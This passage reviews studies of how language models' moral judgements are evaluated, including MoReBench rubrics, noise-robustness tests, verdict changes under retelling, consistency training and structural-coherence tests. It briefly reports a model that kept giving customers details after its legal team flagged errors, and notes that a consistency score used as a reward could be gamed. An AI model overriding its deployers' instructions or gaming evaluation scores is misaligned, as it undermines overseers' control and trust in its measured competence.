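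To check that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write analyses of 30 cases, some arguing for one option and some for the other. The best analyses on each side scored about the same. Good, middling and poor analyses received significantly different scores, so the rubrics measure something that philosophers recognise as quality. But people wrote the rubrics, so if none of the experts thought of the patients who never reach the waiting list, an answer that mentions them earns no extra credit.

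Marking every criterion by hand would take too long, so another language model does it. When two experts marked the same answers, they agreed well but not perfectly. The researchers compared several models with the experts and chose one that was nearly as accurate as the best for about an eightieth of the cost. In its weakest category, it scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. Some of the difference between two tested models' scores may therefore come from errors in the marking.

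The researchers mainly scored the reasoning that models write before their final answers. On average, it met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. (These averages are from the paper's table; its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Small models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company. The researchers suspect this is because small models write out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion, so they also calculated a score that penalises length.

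### Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar thought these results made the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might contain, but the models had written ordinary answers, which leave out much of what a writer knows. So they had the models write rubrics too. On 100 of the cases, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of the points in the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68 and 72 on those cases.

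The 89% coverage is good evidence that the models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant, but weaker evidence that they can tell which points matter most, because a model can include nearly everything in a long list without weighing any of it. Four much smaller models covered almost as much, 81% to 86%, although their ordinary answers scored only 54 to 58. Either the points were fairly obvious or the marking model was too loose in matching criteria. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher, working alone, would cover, since 89% would be remarkable if that figure were 70%.

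Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side made. They used 100 cases chosen because the human rubrics seemed to have the most points of their own. Adding up the comparisons with 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the humans made. Most of the models' lead came from advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The totals were nearly equal for points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles combined, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the humans. Zhu and Lazar accept that advice about reasoning may not count as a moral consideration.

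Their most striking result was that models scored much higher after the human rubrics were rewritten. MoReBench's experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, and not to tie them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with each gaining 17 to 21 points.

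That jump could mean that the more general criteria are fairer or that they are too lenient. Suppose a criterion in the kidney case requires an answer to notice that Daniel missed his appointments while his mother was dying, and a more general version asks only whether the answer considers Daniel's circumstances. If the original demanded one particular argument, the new version is fairer. But if the nurse's note is the detail that a wise doctor would have found, the new version gives full marks to an answer that missed it. A more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so scores would have gone up in either case.

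A separate comparison partly supports the first reading. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same or a closely related point, and scored the same answer against both. The answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the human version 81.4% of the time. The gap was still four percentage points among the pairs with the most similar content. Human criteria often combined several demands, such as a solution that was both suitable and humane, although the experts were instructed to test one thing at a time. Some of the low scores therefore came from how the experts wrote their rubrics, though eight points is much less than the 18 that the rewriting added.

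The results for small models suggest that the rewritten test has become too easy. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 89.0 on it, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2 and above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Most of the rewritten positive criteria were met by both small comparison models. These models may analyse moral cases almost as well as models many times their size, but it is at least as likely that the new criteria no longer separate good analyses from adequate ones.

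Models also did nearly all the work of the reanalysis. One flagged human criteria as faulty and rewrote them, a second approved the changes, and a third marked the answers. GPT-5.4's score rose by 19.6 points, slightly more than the average of 18.4, but two other models gained more, so there is little sign of bias towards its own answers. However, Machidon and colleagues found that leading models' verdicts and reasons were more alike than people's. If models also tend to favour the same ways of phrasing a moral point, a second model is a weak check on the first, and the new criteria would raise the scores of all the models tested. A few philosophers who did not know which version was which could have judged whether the new criteria were fairer or just looser.

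Zhu and Lazar did not have people write analyses for comparison, and they acknowledge that without this, nobody can say whether a given score is better or worse than a human's. The closest substitute is the expert analyses in *MoReBench*, the best of which averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If this means 53 and 55 out of 100, the experts did worse than all 13 models did before the rewriting. But the formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 is equivalent to about 77 out of 100, which is better than all 13. Even if the scale were clear, the comparison would be unfair because the experts wrote only about 500 words per case and covered only 30 cases.

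### The case against ethics benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions together with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build one for ethics, however carefully they collect the answers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare a model's answers with.
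2. A benchmark for ethics therefore assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them.
3. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, so researchers may not take them for granted.
4. What the tests actually contain is data about what people say, and what people say does not settle what anyone ought to do.
5. So a model's score measures agreement with those people, and says nothing about how ethical the model is.

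The Moral Machine website asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. If most people would spare the young before the old, a car that does the same agrees with most people, but that doesn't show that the car is right. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that philosophers invented trolley problems to bring out conflicts between intuitions, so the problems have no established correct answers. He worries that the more researchers rely on such tests, the harder it will be for them to notice that they are measuring opinion.

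LaCroix and Luccioni also worry about advertising. A company whose car scored well could call it more ethical than a competitor's, and buyers might trust it as a result. A high score on a language test can mislead people too, but misplaced trust in a car could get people killed. Finally, they argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because real situations vary endlessly and the rare ones missing from the test may be the ones where a bad decision does the most harm.

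The second step of the argument is too strong. A constructivist, who thinks the right answer depends on a procedure of reasoning, can also say that a label is wrong, and so can a relativist who thinks the labellers misapplied their own society's code. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that benchmarks would have different standards under other views, but say that researchers seem to be aiming at moral facts. That may be true of some researchers, but Hendrycks and colleagues said they were predicting widespread judgements, and the objection does not apply to a test presented as doing only that.

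The fourth step is correct that opinion does not settle the matter, but opinion can still be evidence. A patient's report of pain doesn't settle whether her leg is broken, but a doctor would be foolish to ignore it. People's judgements are evidence about right and wrong to the extent that people judge reliably. How reliably they judge is a question for the evidence on human judgement, and the answer may differ between kinds of case. The point about rare situations applies to every kind of test, including driving tests, and is a reason not to conclude too much from a pass.

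LaCroix and Luccioni would rather have researchers talk about values, since this forces them to say whose values a system follows. Anyone who reports a score could easily say whose answers it is based on. For example, they could write "matches the majority of three Central European annotators on 89% of items", which is less impressive than "89% ethical" but accurate.

### Human judgement as the best available proxy

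Any evaluation of a model's ethical judgements has to compare them with something, and human judgement may be the best standard available. This argument for using human answers is strongest for clear cases. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately restricted ETHICS to such cases, and even Snoswell and colleagues, who think ground truth is generally out of reach in ethics, make an exception for extreme cases.

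On clear cases, such as whether a hospital should sell a kidney to the highest bidder, the answer key is almost always right, so most disagreements with it are the model's mistakes. Suppose the key is right on 99% of questions, a model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of the questions, and the model will be wrong in about 92% of those disagreements. If the key were right only 80% of the time, the model would be wrong in less than a third of their disagreements. A low score on clear cases is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, even without a theory of ethics.

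Nobody has measured the 99%, though. People were almost perfectly consistent on the obvious kidney pairs, but people who share a mistake can be just as consistent. Anyone who relies on the answer key has to argue that cases like the kidney sale differ from slavery in Athens, perhaps because people from many societies and with opposing interests give the same answer.

A high score on clear cases is also much less informative than a low one. Most serious candidates will pass, and a model can pass by having learned what people usually say. A harder test has to include cases on which careful people disagree, which are more useful as questions but have a less reliable answer key. In one of the difficult kidney pairs, participants' answers split 53% to 47%. If the majority answer were used as the key, a model that agreed with the 47% would be marked wrong.

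## How machines can be tested without treating human answers as correct

A researcher without a reliable answer key can compare a model's answers with each other. She gives the model Ruth's and Daniel's files, then the same files in the opposite order or with a sentence about the weather added. If the model switches from Ruth to Daniel, that is evidence of error for the same reason as in people, and the average error rate is again at least half the share of answers that change.

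An answer that stays the same under such a change is called invariant. These tests suit machines well because a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so it cannot deliberately make its answers match. Models can fail on very small changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld.

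### A thousand cases with added noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, built a test called MORPH-1K to see whether models still notice what matters when a case comes with irrelevant material. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short stories. Each combined one or two moral concerns, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, with one of four settings: personal relationships, work, social institutions, or people outside one's own group. The researchers kept 1,000, spread almost evenly across the combinations.
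2. They added three kinds of noise. They put an unrelated story before the case, added irrelevant details to the case itself, or placed it after an unrelated chatbot conversation. The unrelated stories could be unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, which made five noisy conditions in total.
3. They asked eight models to list every morally relevant feature of each version. Each model answered three times, and the researchers merged its lists.
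4. A separate program turned the features into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each feature in one list, the researchers found the closest match in the other, then averaged these scores.

The closeness of two features **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

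In one of the stories, Anika's family meets every New Year to divide the care of older relatives. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, because the meeting leaves the same women with the unpaid work each year. Her father thinks the tradition holds the family together. In the noisy version, a clock ticks and a spoon taps a glass while they argue.

The average similarity between clean and noisy lists was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while a model's lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Whatever the noise, every model stayed roughly 0.16 or more above its own figure for unrelated cases. A much weaker model fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect failure. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. The researchers think noise mostly affects how finely models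 divide up the considerations, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to catch some moral changes.

The score is quite coarse. If a model repeated 62% of its features word for word and replaced the other 38% with features no closer than those of an unrelated case, it would score about 0.85 (0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.61). It could get the same score by finding every feature again and wording each one slightly differently. A score for the same clean case asked twice would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't give one. A model that lost only one feature in ten would score about 0.96, even if the lost feature was the nurse's note explaining why Daniel missed his appointments.

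MORPH-1K still depends on people. Stable lists are a good sign only if the lists for the clean cases were good to begin with. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with human answers, and on work such as *MoReBench*, as evidence that those lists were good. Those studies mostly tested older models on different cases, and nobody rated these eight models' lists for the 1,000 stories.

People also have to decide what is irrelevant. Two experts checked 30 of the stories with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions did not matter. But the noisy version of Anika's story mentions that she works as a nurse. In an argument about who should look after elderly relatives, some people would think it relevant that she has nursing skills, or that she already spends her working week caring for others. A model that added her job to its list would get a lower similarity score, even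 though the job might matter.

### The same quarrel told another way

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say it could not give a verdict. Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the core conflict.

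The researchers also changed how they asked the question while keeping the posts the same. The table shows how often each kind of change altered the verdict.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | The weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | "I" becomes "the main person" | 24.3% |
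| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Moved to a separate message from the post | 22.5% |
| Form of the answer | Free advice instead of a fixed list of verdicts | 55% |

If point of view makes no moral difference and each quarrel has one right verdict, then on average at least 12% of the verdicts the third row is based on were wrong.

Even the surface edits probably changed a few verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say these edits had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, since the models' verdicts varied across three runs on 8.3% of the original posts. But three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from the usual verdict. These figures imply that a single new run would differ on only roughly 3% to 6% of posts.

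The last three rows of the table need more caution. They come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. More than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other person, and those were the hardest to shift, so the smaller sample overstates how often verdicts change in the full collection. In the last row, another model sorted the free advice into the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample, they agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% is probably sorting error.

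In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her Earl Grey. Caffeine has often made her very anxious, so he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

His remark adds nothing about what happened in the kitchen, but it does reveal something about him, and a friend hearing the story might also become less sympathetic. Other persuasive remarks, such as an admission that this was not the first time, are plainly evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this, and hold that only the surface and point-of-view edits should leave the verdict unchanged.

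Even a change in point of view might justify a different verdict. Someone who describes his own quarrel has a reason to leave out the worst of what he did, and a sensible listener allows for that. The same story told about "the main person" sounds like a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how responsible people seem. At least some of the 24.3% may therefore be a reasonable response to a different kind of testimony. It is harder to excuse a verdict that changes because the model has to give its explanation first.

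### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The disagreement with MORPH-1K is smaller than it looks. The surface edits, which most resemble MORPH-1K's irrelevant details, changed few verdicts. The large changes came from retelling the story or asking the question differently, neither of which MORPH-1K tested.

The two studies also measured different things. A model might list Ruth's years on dialysis and Daniel's extra years of life every time, yet choose Ruth in one version and Daniel in the next because it weighed these facts differently. MORPH-1K would count this as stable, but a study of verdicts would record a change. The standards for stability also differed. To pass MORPH-1K, a model's lists only had to be more alike than lists for unrelated cases, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted every move between five verdicts.

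The choice of cases also matters. For MORPH-1K, the researchers preferred stories that clearly illustrated a moral concern. The Reddit posts included many close calls, and verdicts changed most often when the models had first blamed nobody or everybody.

The MORPH-1K models were also about a year newer, and the researchers set them to reason at length. That may have helped, but in the Reddit study, four models designed to reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the question format changed.

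### Giving people the same tests

Neither study gave the altered cases to people, so neither can show whether machines are less consistent than humans. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas and found that the models had a stronger bias towards inaction. The models also decided differently depending on whether "yes" meant acting or not acting, a yes–no bias that people did not share.

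A yes–no bias is clear evidence of error. If a model answers "no" when asked whether Ruth should get the kidney rather than Daniel, and "no" again when the names are swapped, it has rejected both possible choices. Leaning towards inaction is not such clear evidence, because many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, the models might have been closer to the truth than the human participants were.

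Comparing machines with people shows which faults machines have picked up from people and which they have made worse. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports a similar pattern in judgements of character based on faces. GPT-4o and other models appeared more biased than people when judging competence, the only trait with comparable human data. The same effect appeared when the models rated faces on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two. The researchers caution that the models were told to rely on their instincts when unsure.

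Comparing models with people does not show which biases to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so choosing which ones a model should keep is an ethical decision. The argument is convincing for a preference for inaction, but nobody has a reason to keep a bias toward answering "yes" or "no".

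### Training that improved consistency but not judgement

Training models to be consistent can go wrong even if inconsistency proves error, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They tried to improve the judgment of a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, by training it to argue better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for writing the ones it preferred. It compared each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

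The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside the training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

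The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, and it used "must" and "should" more often. But it also accepted the user's framing more often, which could mean, for example, helping a man get an apology from his sister without asking whether he owes her one.

The third measure also tests consistency, because the model was given each side's account of the same dispute and sided with whoever was narrating. Training made the model more consistent when the order of the options changed, but hardly at all when the narrator changed. The model became less consistent at a related task, comparing arguments written by people. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

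Giving the untrained model four worked examples had an even more uneven effect. The model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the order changed, and it sided with the narrator much less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

The experiment used one small model and trained it only once with the main method. The rise in accepted framings was small, although there was also an increase when a larger model scored the same answers. The fall in accuracy on fables depends on an answer key that gives each fable one moral, and the framing measure counts accepting a user's framing as a mistake, though the user is sometimes right. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a model can become more consistent without judging better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that a hospital that checked such a model only by reordering its options would be reassured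 by the training.

### Conditions that come before a choice of values

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose testing more than one kind of consistency. They argue that whichever values people want a system to follow, it first has to behave as though it follows some policy. They set four conditions:

- Stability: rewording a case should not change how often the system acts.
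- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the system may keep its answer or move steadily towards another, but should not swing back and forth.
- Decisiveness: it should make the same choice nearly every time it meets the same case.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in charge permits it, the system should choose it.

The researchers tested nine models as agents that had to act or hold back. In the first scenario, the agent finds a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. The danger rises in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. In the second scenario, the agent can sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a question about data privacy directly or only link to the policy. The researchers did not say which choice was right. They wrote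 five versions of each scenario at each step and ran each version 100 times.

To score monotonicity, they divide the net change in how often a model acts by the total change, after allowing for chance. A model that acts 20%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 80% of the time as the danger rises has a net change of 60 points and a total of 80, so it scores about 0.75. Decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × (average of *p*(1 − *p*)),

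where *p* is the share of runs in which the model acts at each step. Acting half the time gives 0, and acting 90% of the time gives 0.64. The overall score multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so failing one condition completely gives zero overall.

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. The models did better on monotonicity, where only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9.

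In these scenarios, rewording changed how often GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus acted by up to 97, 86 and 55 percentage points, respectively. MORPH-1K tested the same three models, and their lists of relevant features stayed fairly stable. The age of the models therefore cannot fully explain why models seem more stable in studies of lists than in studies of decisions.

Models with different values can get similar scores. In the data-privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave customers the details, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them 85% to 90% of the time. Their overall scores were nearly the same, 0.81 and 0.80. Claude lost marks because it still gave the details after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online.

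Libert and colleagues describe Pareto viability as their only normative commitment, but decisiveness is also one. If Ruth's and Daniel's claims were equal, drawing a card would be a fair way to choose, and a model that did so would score zero. The two measures also overlap, so the low overall scores partly count the same fault twice. A model that always acts under three of the five wordings and never under the other two is perfectly predictable given the wording, but its decisiveness score is 0.04 because the formula averages over wordings first.

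The 99-point swing doesn't depend on a formula, and it is a good reason not to trust a test that uses one wording. It does not establish the stronger suggestion that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that people can align with human values. The researchers used only three scenarios and built each to have two defensible answers, and people also waver in such cases. The researchers advise against using the score as a training reward because, as they acknowledge, a model could raise it by sticking rigidly to one rule.

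### Testing for the right reasons

A model that always chose Ruth, whatever the files said, would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details, so a researcher also has to change something relevant. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, including Joshua May, propose this as part of their programme in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

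The paper names three obstacles to finding out whether a model gives good answers for good reasons. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having the competence behind it, for example by repeating what experts wrote about familiar test questions. Models can also be brittle. In one case the paper cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

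The second obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that a moral decision involves many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance depends on the context. The third, moral pluralism, is that standards vary between cultures and areas of life, while companies offer the same system worldwide.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test tries to make the model fail by using new questions in which familiar cues suggest the wrong answer. UAB Reporter mentions one in which artificial insemination creates very odd family relationships. A model that judges by resemblance might condemn this as incest, though no incest takes place.

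A confirmatory test is meant to provide positive evidence that the model responds to the right considerations. The researchers want testers to change relevant details as well as irrelevant ones. For example, cutting Ruth's time on dialysis from five years to five months should weaken her claim to the kidney. If the model then favours her more strongly, it has responded wrongly to the change, regardless of which patient should have received the kidney in the original case.

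This would be an improvement on checking invariance alone, but it relies more heavily on human judgement because testers have to decide which details matter and which way each should change the answer. For pluralism, the paper suggests a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures, so people in each culture would have to supply those judgements. The programme is still a proposal and has produced no scores. May told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence. That is a reasonable default if the right tests do not exist yet, but nobody has shown that current systems lack moral competence.

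### What a model could pass and still get wrong

| Method | What a failure can reveal | What a model could do and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | Clutter changes which considerations it notices | Weigh those considerations badly |
| Retelling the story | The verdict depends on how someone tells it | Give the same wrong verdict every time |
| Giving people the same test | It has a bias that people lack or have less of | Share a bias with everyone |
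| Structural conditions | Its choices depend on wording, or swing as the stakes rise | Follow a bad policy steadily |
| Changing relevant details | It ignores something the testers think should count | Share the testers' mistakes |

A model that always puts patients with severe learning disabilities last could still list the same features in every noisy version, give the same verdict however the story is told, and respond correctly when Ruth's years on dialysis change. Researchers could expose the fault by adding a learning disability to Daniel's file and checking whether his chances stay the same. But they would have to think of this test and believe that the disability should make no difference. A team that agreed with the model would count the lower ranking as a correct response to a relevant detail.
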